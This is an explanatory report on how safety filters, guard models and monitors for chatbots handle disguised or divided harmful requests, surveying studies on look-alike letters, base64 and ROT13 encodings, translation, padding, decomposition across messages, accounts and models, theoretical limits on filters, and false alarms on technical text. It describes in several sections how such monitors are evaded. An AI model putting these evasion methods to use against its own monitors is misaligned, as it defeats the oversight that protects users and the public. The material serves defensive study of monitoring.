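A computer stores each character as a number, and a filter compares the numbers. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, while a Cyrillic letter that looks identical is number 1072. If the "a" in "sandwich" is Cyrillic, the word no longer matches the entry on the filter's list.

Normalisation can reverse many such changes. The filter deletes invisible characters and uses a table to convert look-alike letters, but this conversion also causes errors. The Russian word for litter, "сор", is written in Cyrillic letters that look like "cop", so a filter that converts them and has "cop" on its list will flag Russian text about rubbish. Digits are also ambiguous, because "1" can stand for "i", "l" or the number one. A filter that converts "5" to "s" turns the paper size A5 into "as".

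Converting characters cannot restore a missing letter. The filter can instead block any string within one typing error of a listed word. If an error is a changed, missing or extra letter, or a swapped pair, 441 strings are one error away from "sandwich", and none of them is a common English word. The method works badly for short words. A filter that allowed one error in "ham" would also block "jam", "him" and "harm".

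### Why fragments survive and tokens do not

Lexical classifiers that count short character sequences handle misspelling better than whole-word matching does. "Sandwich" contains six three-letter sequences: "san", "and", "ndw", "dwi", "wic" and "ich". Changing one letter changes at most three of them, and the rest still contribute to the score. If each letter has a 10% chance of being altered, the whole word stays intact only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), but each sequence stays intact 73% of the time (0.9³). On average, more than four of the six remain. However, these sequences are less specific than whole words, and unrelated words can share them, as "thousand" does with "san" and "and".

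A transformer receives tokens instead of letters. Its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary in which a common word is often a single token. When a letter changes, the word is no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces that may have little to do with the original meaning. For example, "sandwhich" might become "sand", "wh" and "ich".

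Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much small edits change the token sequence in five families of tokeniser. Changing one character altered the sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting a whole word. They also tested nine models that score how similar two sentences are. The models kept 87% to 89% of their normal performance when 10% of the words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were changed. Part of the gap arises because a text has several times as many characters as words, so changing 10% of the characters takes many more edits.

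To test the explanation, Tao and colleagues gave four models the same training. One reads single characters, so it has no words to break up. With 10% of characters changed, it kept 70% of its performance, against 49% to 55% for the three that use ordinary tokens. Missing words affected all four about equally. *TokSuite* (2025) similarly found that tokenisers that keep whole words together suffered more from single-character errors than those with smaller units.

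Training on misspelled text helps only modestly. In one of Tao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the share of performance kept on misspelled text from 52% to 59%. All these tests used random errors and none involved a safety filter, so they give a reason to think guard models might be fragile but don't measure how fragile they are. The closest evidence on filters comes from Majhi and colleagues' test of disguised requests. The transformers lost far more accuracy than the character-based SVM, but the SVM may have been trained on disguised examples.

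### The cost of decoding

An encoding rewrites a whole text by a fixed rule, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Base64, which email programs use for attachments, turns every three bytes of data into four characters. The word "sandwich" becomes "c2FuZHdpY2g=", which shares no useful fragment with the original, so even a character-based classifier has nothing to recognise.

Adding a word's base64 form to the blocklist helps little. Base64 encodes text in groups of three bytes, so the same word comes out differently depending on where in a group it starts. Capitalizing a letter also changes the result. The filter has to decode the text before converting it to lower case and checking it against the list, because base64 treats "Y" and "y" as different symbols.

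A filter may need to check several versions of each text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an input filter that decodes seven encodings and then produces four versions of the text: the original, a normalised one, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lower case. It runs 93 regular expressions on each version, or 372 searches per input.

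The extra searches take little compute compared with running a guard model. False alarms are a more serious problem, because there is no certain way to tell which strings are encoded. The plain word "sandwich" is valid base64 because it has eight characters, all in the base64 alphabet. It decodes to six bytes of nonsense. A filter can remove most such accidents by discarding results that are not readable text. A random eight-character string decodes to six readable characters only about once in 380 attempts.

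That check does not help with encodings that turn letters into other letters. One of the seven decoders reverses ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. ROT13 turns "one" into "bar", so a company that banned "bar" would find it in every text that contains "one". The check also does not help when the decoded text is real but irrelevant. Web addresses use "%20" for a space, so an address ending in "ham%20sandwich" decodes to a banned phrase even if the chatbot was only explaining why a link had broken.

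Users can also stack encodings. A filter with seven decoders would have to check as many as 400 versions of a text to cover up to three layers (1 + 7 + 49 + 343), and would still catch only the codes its programmer thought of. A user can invent a new code in the middle of a conversation, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible codes that just rearrange the alphabet.

Encoding defeats an output filter only when the answer itself is encoded, so the model must be able to write the encoding accurately and the user must be able to read it. If a user encodes the request but the model answers in plain English, the output filter finds the banned word in the answer. This gives it an advantage over an input filter, which checks only the encoded request.

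### Six judges under translation and encoding

Monitors that interpret text do better than word lists, but they still miss some altered requests. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared six of these monitors on requests rather than outputs. Five are general language models used as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM. The sixth, JEV, writes no text and returns a probability for each answer to questions set in advance. The study also included two dedicated safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, but not in this comparison, because they cannot answer those questions.

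The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. Before any were disguised, the six judges flagged 79% to 89% of the harmful requests. JEV also flagged 27% of the harmless ones, and the other judges flagged 9% to 17%. Li and colleagues then altered the harmful requests and counted how many of the ones each judge had flagged now got past it.

Between 8% and 14% of requests passed after translation into Chinese, with no clear difference between the judges. Replacing letters with digits got 9% of requests (about seven) past JEV, and base64 got 10% (about eight) past it. Look-alike letters got none past JEV but got some past every other judge. Each of JEV's rates is based on about 80 requests, so a result of 10% could be off by around seven percentage points in either direction.

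The disguise may not have caused all of these passes. When Li and colleagues resent the same unaltered requests, the language models changed 5% to 9% of their decisions and JEV changed 1%. These figures include changes in both directions, so they can't simply be subtracted from the passes, but they suggest that translation may have had little effect on some of the language models.

In the first run of the translation test, 23% to 38% of the translated requests appeared to get past the language models, while only 8% appeared to get past JEV. The translation program had silently refused 43% of the requests, which presumably left many judges with nothing harmful to flag. The gap disappeared once all 100 translations were complete.

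Li and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. This padding changed little, and at most 5% of the requests got past any judge. They call the result inconclusive because they had meant to compare borderline requests with obvious ones, but the requests chosen as borderline turned out to be just as obvious. The effect of padding on borderline requests is therefore still unknown. Padding cannot hide a word from a word list, but it could affect a lexical classifier that adjusts for length, because each suspicious word counts for less in a longer text.

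### Word lists in other languages

Normalisation rules cannot turn the Polish word "kanapka" into "sandwich", so the operator needs a separate list for each language. Translated lists are harder to maintain in some languages than in others.

Polish nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence. "Kanapka" (sandwich) has ten forms, including "kanapce" and "kanapek", where English has two. If each form needs its own entry, a list of 10,000 entries would hold only about 1,000 such nouns. Matching "kanap", the part that all ten forms share, would shorten the list, but it would also match "kanapa" (sofa).

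The Scunthorpe problem recurs in languages written without spaces. The Japanese name for the Tokyo metropolis is 東京都, and its last two characters, 京都, spell Kyoto. A filter that searched for 京都 as a plain string would flag every mention of 東京都. Splitting the text into words before searching prevents this error if the words are split correctly.

There is little evidence on how well word lists perform in such languages. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a guard that combines a dictionary and regular expressions with three neural classifiers. The guard as a whole was 94% accurate on both neutral and adversarial prompts, but this figure does not measure the dictionary's separate contribution.

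Rich inflection also causes trouble for tokenisers. *SuTRA* (2026) tested 10,000 words each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, with typing errors or changed suffixes. With a standard tokeniser, the overlap between a word's pieces before and after the change (shared pieces divided by all distinct pieces) was only 0.31 to 0.39. A learned classifier may therefore treat an ordinary grammatical ending much like a misspelling.

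### Guard models in seventeen languages

A guard model trained on several languages does not need a separate keyword list for each, but its accuracy can still vary widely between them. The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* was tested on model outputs in 1,709 conversations, each presented in 17 languages.

| Language | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% |
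| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% |

Both kinds of error are more common in Thai and Hindi, so moving the threshold would reduce one only by increasing the other. With about 17% of the responses harmful, roughly 20% of the guard's flags were false alarms in English, compared with 45% in Hindi. The results may also somewhat overstate the guard's accuracy, because the developers based part of its training data on its failures on the same benchmark.

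Other guards mostly fail by missing harmful text. According to *SingGuard* (2026), several reach high precision by flagging too little text in languages other than English. On multilingual responses, 96% of Llama Guard 3's flags were correct, but it caught only 57% of the harmful responses. Its accuracy was still 92%, because most of the responses were harmless and it let them pass.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on an earlier guard for requests, argues that such models can reason in other languages but have not been trained to distinguish harmful from harmless content in them. The results for responses in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) support this. WildGuard's F1 falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while a version of Qwen3Guard, which was trained on many languages, scores 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic.

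Training in the language can nearly close the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) has an average F1 on responses of 0.884 across ten Indian languages, compared with 0.894 in English. HaloGuard's weak Hindi result is therefore unlikely to be due to Hindi itself, although the two guards were evaluated on different tests. For languages with little training data, *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones and trains a classifier on 13 of them, one or two from each group, in the hope that the rest will benefit.

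An operator could instead translate every output into English and apply a single filter. This adds a delay, and the translation can lose the word the filter would have matched. In one set of test prompts, translation had turned a phrase about starting a car without its key into one about warming the car.

### The model's failure and the monitor's

That mistranslation comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests without a separate filter. The researchers sent each of 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations, which were models from five families at various sampling settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses.

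A raw failure rate mixes several causes, so the researchers separated them with a formula from educational testing. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ turns a score into a probability, as in logistic regression. The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general safety, and δ adjusts this for the language. The second describes the task: β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

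Suppose α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 1. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If the same prompt in Swahili has γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, with no change in δ, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. Two-thirds of the added difficulty comes from this particular prompt (τ) and one-third from the language (γ).

Some model families were least safe in languages with little training data, as is commonly believed, but others were not. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but this explained only about 2% of its responses.

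Translation quality also explained little of the pattern, accounting for about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values and judged that 12 contained ideas that were foreign to the culture or no longer sounded threatening in it.

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the monitor misses it, so the two failure rates multiply. If HaloGuard's miss rates applied to Grok's answers, and its miss rate in Bengali were the same as in Hindi, about 1.0% of harmful prompts would get a harmful answer past the monitor in English (22% × 4.6%) and 2.7% in Bengali (12.3% × 22.2%). Grok with HaloGuard would then be less safe in Bengali than in English, even though Grok alone is safer in Bengali. The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors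 are independent of the model's, which may not be true, but it shows why an operator needs both rates for each language.

### A Japanese filter meets English

Some filters compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A multilingual model should give a question and its translation similar numbers, so a filter built in one language might work in another.

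In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested two filters for a Japanese chatbot about export controls. The filters check requests and reject off-topic questions, whether harmful or not. One averages the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and rejects any question whose embedding is too far from that average. The other is an SVM trained on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. All the training questions were in Japanese.

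The researchers translated 34 off-topic questions into English, and the filters rejected 27 to 34 of them, depending on the embedding model. The researchers conclude that the strongest multilingual models transfer well. But a filter using a model trained only on Japanese also rejected all 34, which suggests that English text may look off-topic simply because it is unfamiliar. The test included no permitted questions in English, so a filter that rejected everything in English would have scored perfectly.

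The result also depends on how a filter treats unfamiliar text by default. These filters allow only text that resembles a permitted example, so they tend to reject unfamiliar text. A filter that blocks only text resembling a harmful example would tend to let it through. Most output filters work the second way, so a high rejection rate here is weak evidence of how well they would perform.

Added words affected the SVM much more than translation did. In a separate test on 336 Japanese questions, the SVM with the strongest embedding model rejected 98% of off-topic questions that began with one export-control term, but only 51% of those that began with five. The filter based on the average, using the same embeddings, rejected at least 98% throughout. Harmless padding had little effect on the judges in Li and colleagues' study, but Rzepka and colleagues chose words from the topic that the filter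 was meant to permit.

### What a weaker filter cannot recognise

In most of these cases the model can do something that the filter cannot, such as decode text or read Hindi. A better filter can narrow this gap, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter with much less computing power than the model cannot always close it. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a possible model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than that model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

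The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of work to solve. A standard puzzle repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after division by a very large number n. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors do not speed it up. Whoever created n by multiplying two primes has a shortcut and can lock a message quickly. The model has time to unlock the message, but the filter does not and so cannot distinguish it from the random variation in any innocent prompt.

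How far this applies in practice depends on four assumptions:

- The filter does much less computing than the model. This is true of every word list and of most guard models.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have well-studied candidates.
- The filter cannot see inside the model. This is true of most filters sold separately, but not of probes.
- The model finds the hidden message, solves the puzzle and obeys. Ordinary chatbots are not built to do this.

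The last assumption is the weakest. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but it does not show how often a filter will fail with an existing one. Word lists already fail on much simpler disguises.

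A second theorem covers output filters, including some that do more computing than the model. It applies only when detecting the harm in an answer takes an enormous amount of work. Ball and colleagues note that when harm is easy to recognise, building an output filter is trivial. A capable reader can usually recognise harmful instructions that a user could read and follow, so the theorem has little bearing on them. It matters more for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

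## Harm divided among several messages

Decomposition divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Rewording, encoding and translation leave the harmful content in one text, where a capable enough reader could find it, but with decomposition there may be no harmful text to find. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a chatbot for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

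### Why a perfect classifier passes every part

Suppose the company now bans instructions for making a sandwich. In three separate chats, a user asks how thick to slice a loaf, which cheese keeps its shape when cut, and how to keep stacked layers of food from sliding apart. Together the answers explain how to make a sandwich, but each would also suit someone making toast, a cheeseboard or a layer cake.

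A monitor that judges each answer alone must treat identical answers the same way. Suppose it is meant to stop people from making sandwiches, and 100,000 people ask how to slice bread, 20 of whom want to make a sandwich. The monitor can block all 100,000 answers, with a precision of 0.02%, or pass them all and catch none of the 20. Better training cannot help, because both groups receive the same text and differ only in their other chats. This limit applies to word lists and even to a classifier that never misjudges a text.

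In practice, the parts rarely look this harmless, because the choice of questions often reveals some of the purpose. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had a language model divide biology questions into parts, using some questions that chatbots refuse and others that they answer. They then tested whether Llama Guard 3 could tell the two sets of parts apart. The test covered requests, not answers. The guard's AUROC was 0.60, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.71 when the same kinds of question came as jailbreaks. Training the guard on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The guard can therefore distinguish the parts to some extent, but less reliably than jailbreaks, even after training on examples of the same attack.

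Dividing a question among several messages also worked better than jailbreaks against GPT-5, the most cautious model in the study. On 50 multiple-choice questions that GPT-5 almost always refused, this method led to 51% correct answers, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak. Dividing questions that a model would answer anyway lowered accuracy.

### Limits in principle

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. The rule that defines P can be semantic, such as "no instructions for a crime", or syntactic, such as "no word from this list".

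One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This means no filter can always tell whether code written by a model is malicious. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

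Another argument concerns codes and does apply to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse the code, but the filter checks only the answer and doesn't know which code the model used.
- If a text is forbidden, its coded version is forbidden too for anyone who can decode it.

Suppose the filter permits "Good morning" and forbids a sandwich recipe. Some code encodes the recipe as "Good morning", so the filter must forbid "Good morning" too. The same reasoning applies to any permitted text, so the filter must permit either every text or none.

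The proof is sound, but the third assumption is very hard to meet. A code that turns a whole recipe into "Good morning" has to contain the recipe, so anyone who could write it would not need the chatbot. Real attackers would have to use codes they can write without knowing the answer in advance. The result also does not hold in this form if the filter reads the request, because the user has to describe the code there.

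The argument from composition needs no code. A forbidden text w can be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the parts e₁ to eₙ are all permitted and S is the structure that joins them. When the parts come from separate conversations, the filter can check that each one is in P but has neither the other parts nor S. This applies to syntactic rules as well as semantic ones. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different answers still lets through one bit of information each time, like "yes" and "no" in a guessing game. A long enough series could in theory convey any text.

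The user's success then depends on knowing S. Every text is made of letters, which any useful filter permits, but only someone who already has the text knows their order. S is obvious for a sandwich, but it may be the hardest part of a difficult scientific process to learn. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues therefore say that the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

A provider could limit the model to approved answers and check every combination in advance, but 1,000 approved answers make about 166 million sets of three. The researchers recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where access controls and user monitoring reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

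### Measuring what a series of answers gives away

If no single answer is forbidden, counting forbidden answers will not measure the danger. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer an attacker gets to the answer to a forbidden question. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the chatbot, and p′ the probability afterwards. Then

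leakage = p′ × ln(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the factor p′ gives more weight to growth that ends near certainty. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

The measure can cover a series of answers. If three answers raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.4, then to 0.6 and then to 0.9, the total leakage is 1.15. Scoring each answer separately and adding the scores would give only about 0.8.

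Glukhov, Han and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions that Llama Guard 3 flags, and used the same guard to check both requests and answers. They used one language model to try to extract information from a larger one, usually in about six exchanges. On biology questions, dividing a question among several messages leaked about twice as much information as a common jailbreak method (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, 0.59 against 0.28 with another). It also set off the guard less than a third as often. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage was statistically clear for only one of the two attacking models.

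The measure suits testing better than live monitoring because it relies on these probabilities, which a researcher can read from a language model but a provider cannot read from a person.

The paper also proves that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. Guaranteeing that 100 independent answers leak at most 1 in total therefore means limiting each answer to 0.01.

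One filter that achieves this releases the real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the probability is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. Harmless users would then get an answer one time in fifty when the filter applies to their questions. Other filters may withhold less, but the researchers prove that any filter with such a guarantee limits what harmless users can learn when their questions resemble the attacker's.

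### Reading the answer with its question

Harm can be divided between as few as two messages, a question and its answer. In 2025 Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers still judged the two separately. Sharma and colleagues had language models generate training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

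People also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none of them got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But that prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is weak evidence of how a usable system would perform. In a sample of those attacks, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% when the researchers added the input classifier and 0.5% when they added the output classifier too.

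Sharma and colleagues point out that needing many parts can also work against an attacker. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a process has ten steps and the chance of a detailed answer is 60% for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent. The need for many parts hinders an attacker only if the filter recognises some of those parts as harmful.

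In their report on the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that later tests found. Some attackers scattered fragments of a request through a longer harmless text and relied on the model to put them together. Others got the model to answer in substitute terms that seemed harmless to anyone who had not read the request. Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

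The successor therefore checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. The table adds two later designs to the comparison of separate and joint classifiers, and shows compute relative to the separate classifiers.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | Traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
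| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same in two stages | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading both together required 50% more computation, but the later designs saved more than that. The probe in the last design adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

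The fall in refusals from 0.38 percentage points to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The counts of weaknesses are also small, and the rewards and target questions changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that worked on most questions against the two-stage design that lacked the probe.

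### Following a whole conversation

Anthropic's newer classifier can use earlier messages in the same conversation, but reading long conversations takes a lot of computation. In *Defensive M2S*, Hyunjun Kim (2026) calculates how many tokens must be processed to prepare training data and train a guard to detect attacks at any point in a conversation. A conversation with 20 exchanges and 100 tokens per message requires 82,000 tokens, because the program has to reprocess all the text so far at each step.

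Kim's alternative keeps only the user's messages and turns them into a single list, which needs about 2,000 tokens. Kim trained three guards on 779 conversations and tested them on 2,037 jailbreak attempts, each spread over several messages. The lists used hyphens, numbers or lines of Python code. The table shows average recall over three runs.

| Guard | Full conversation | Best list format | Worst list format |
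|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 30.6% |

Compression reduced the text to be checked by about 94%, but only Qwen3Guard improved, and only when each line began with a hyphen. When the lines began with numbers instead, its recall was 33.6%. A guard that had learned to recognise attacks should not depend so much on how each line begins.

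Kim reports no false positive rate for Qwen3Guard, so its high recall could partly result from flagging too much. The only false positive rates reported are for Llama Guard, which flagged one or two of 93 harmless conversations. The method also discards the model's answers, so it cannot serve as an output filter.

Many multi-turn attacks lead gradually to an answer that is harmful in itself, so they are not decomposition in the strict sense. Glukhov, Han and colleagues note that an output filter can still block that answer. Kim's test attacks include some of these gradual attacks.

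A monitor can also save space by storing a few running measurements instead of the text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes one that tracks how far the subject has drifted, how much information has been disclosed, and whether the model's refusals have softened. The paper evaluates detectors partly by time to detection, since a flag is of little use once the user has the last part of the harmful content.

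### How false alarms grow with the record

A longer record gives a monitor more evidence but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, and acts on a single flag. The chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% in a conversation of 100 messages (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 63% for an account with 1,000. Adding up suspicion scores has the same drawback. Each harmless message adds a little to the total, so a user who sends enough of them will pass any fixed threshold.

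A sequential test can limit false alarms for a record of any length. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets out one that comes from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting when an AI agent is failing at its task. Applied to harmful conversations, the test keeps a running ratio:

M = (probability of the scores so far if the conversation is harmful) / (probability if it is harmless).

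The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, so the chance that a harmless conversation ever triggers it is at most α. If α is 1%, the threshold is 100.

Suppose a simple filter flags 3% of messages in harmful conversations and 1% in harmless ones. Each flag multiplies M by 3, and each unflagged message multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the fifth flag comes after 40 unflagged messages, M is about 107 and the monitor raises an alarm. If it comes after 100 unflagged messages, M is only about 32 and there is no alarm. Harmless messages usually lower M, which protects people who send many messages from false alarms but also helps an attacker who mixes in many harmless ones.

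The strict limit on false alarms requires knowing the true probabilities. A variant that sets its threshold from sample data catches more, but its limit holds only with high probability. Even a strict limit of 1% may be too loose if harmful accounts are rare, because most alarms would then be false.

### A memory for each account

A monitor that follows only one conversation loses its record when the user starts another, so Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested monitors that keep a record for each user. The simplest looks at the user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked well when half the requests were part of an attack, but failed when harmless requests pushed the suspicious ones out of the record.

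Their second design uses a fine-tuned Llama Guard to score each request as it arrives, and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history. A language model then classifies the user as harmful or not based on those 30 requests together. With Llama-3-70B as the classifier, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the classifier can connect the requests.

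This design still raised many more false alarms when attackers mixed in harmless requests. The length of a user's history is a problem here too. If 5% of a harmless user's requests look suspicious, 10 requests produce on average less than one suspicious entry, while 400 produce about 20, enough to fill two-thirds of the record. The reader then has to recognise that those 20 entries are unrelated.

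### Parts sent from different accounts

Tracking each account's messages fails if the parts of a harmful request come from several accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that using several accounts is harder, because new accounts take effort to set up and may need separate means of payment, and switching between them can itself look unusual. Providers could also verify customers' identities, as banks do.

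*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's own simulation, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack divided within one conversation at a modest false positive rate, but only 20% of those divided among accounts.

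Their alternative links related requests from different users. A standard monitor assigns a suspicion score to each request together with its conversation so far. The system then uses embeddings to group the request with others that have similar meanings, and keeps the most suspicious entries in each group. When the highest scores in a group exceed a threshold in total, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related entries together. This happens so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

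| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helps, but both monitors do worse as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The false positive rates are also too high for general use. A rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrong refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses even one of its requests, so an attacker who is caught may already have most of the parts.

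Six people with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months and found two main faults. Changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups, which delayed review. Ambiguous entries could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms for later users. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several groups and removing duplicate entries. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same text across accounts.

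### Parts sent to different models

A provider that links all its accounts still has only its own records. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a weaker model helped by a frontier model completed more malicious tasks than either did alone. The frontier model's provider would have records of only harmless related tasks. If the weaker model runs on the attacker's own computer, the harmful request and the finished answer never pass through any company's filter.

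## False alarms on harmless technical text

Filters are particularly at risk of blocking harmless text when it is technical, because programmers, chemists and doctors routinely use the words and strings that filters search for.

### Why harmless text matches

Many trigger words have a technical sense. Programmers kill a process when they stop a running program, sulfur poisons a catalyst by making it inactive, and nurses inject vaccines. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) contrast the requests "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?". Their guard checks requests and marks the words behind each decision. To train it, they measure how one-sided each word's use is in the training data:

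polarisation = |safe uses − unsafe uses| / (safe uses + unsafe uses).

If "kill" has 90 unsafe uses and 10 safe ones, its score is 0.8. Training then adds an extra penalty when the guard misclassifies "kill" in the first request, where the word has its usual unsafe meaning. It adds none for the second, because "kill" has its less common, safe meaning there.

A word list cannot make that exception. Because harmful text is so rare in real traffic, most of the list's matches on "kill" could be harmless.

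Other technical text names a danger to prevent it. A label that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia has to name both, and a security guide has to describe the attack it defends against. The words have their dangerous meaning in these texts, which differ from harmful text only in their purpose.

Code and its documentation also contain strings that look like secrets or attacks. Git, a widely used tool for tracking changes to code, normally identifies each change by a string of 40 digits and letters from a to f. A filter that blocks any run of 40 letters and digits to catch access keys will block every message that gives a change's full identifier. A pattern for `DROP TABLE`, a database command that attackers can use to delete data, also matches a tutorial that quotes the command to explain how to prevent such attacks.

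### One rule and eleven harmless sentences

Suppose an output filter blocks any text that contains "attack", "inject", "kill" or "poison". It ignores case and matches whole words.

| Field | Harmless output | Listed words found |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | "Kill the process if it stops responding." | kill |
| Programming | "Inject the database connection when the program starts." | inject |
| Programming | "Check every form field to prevent an injection attack." | attack |
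| Programming | "Restart the server after the update." | none |
| Chemistry | "Traces of sulfur can poison the catalyst." | poison |
| Chemistry | "Hydroxide ions attack the carbon atom." | attack |
| Chemistry | "Rinse the flask with distilled water." | none |
| Medicine | "Antibiotics kill bacteria but not viruses." | kill |
| Medicine | "If a child swallows bleach, call a poison centre." | poison |
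| Medicine | "A heart attack can kill within minutes." | attack, kill |
| Medicine | "The injection may leave a small bruise." | none |

The filter blocks eight of the eleven examples. Its false alarm rate in real use would be much lower, because most technical sentences contain none of these words, but the examples show how hard the errors are to fix.

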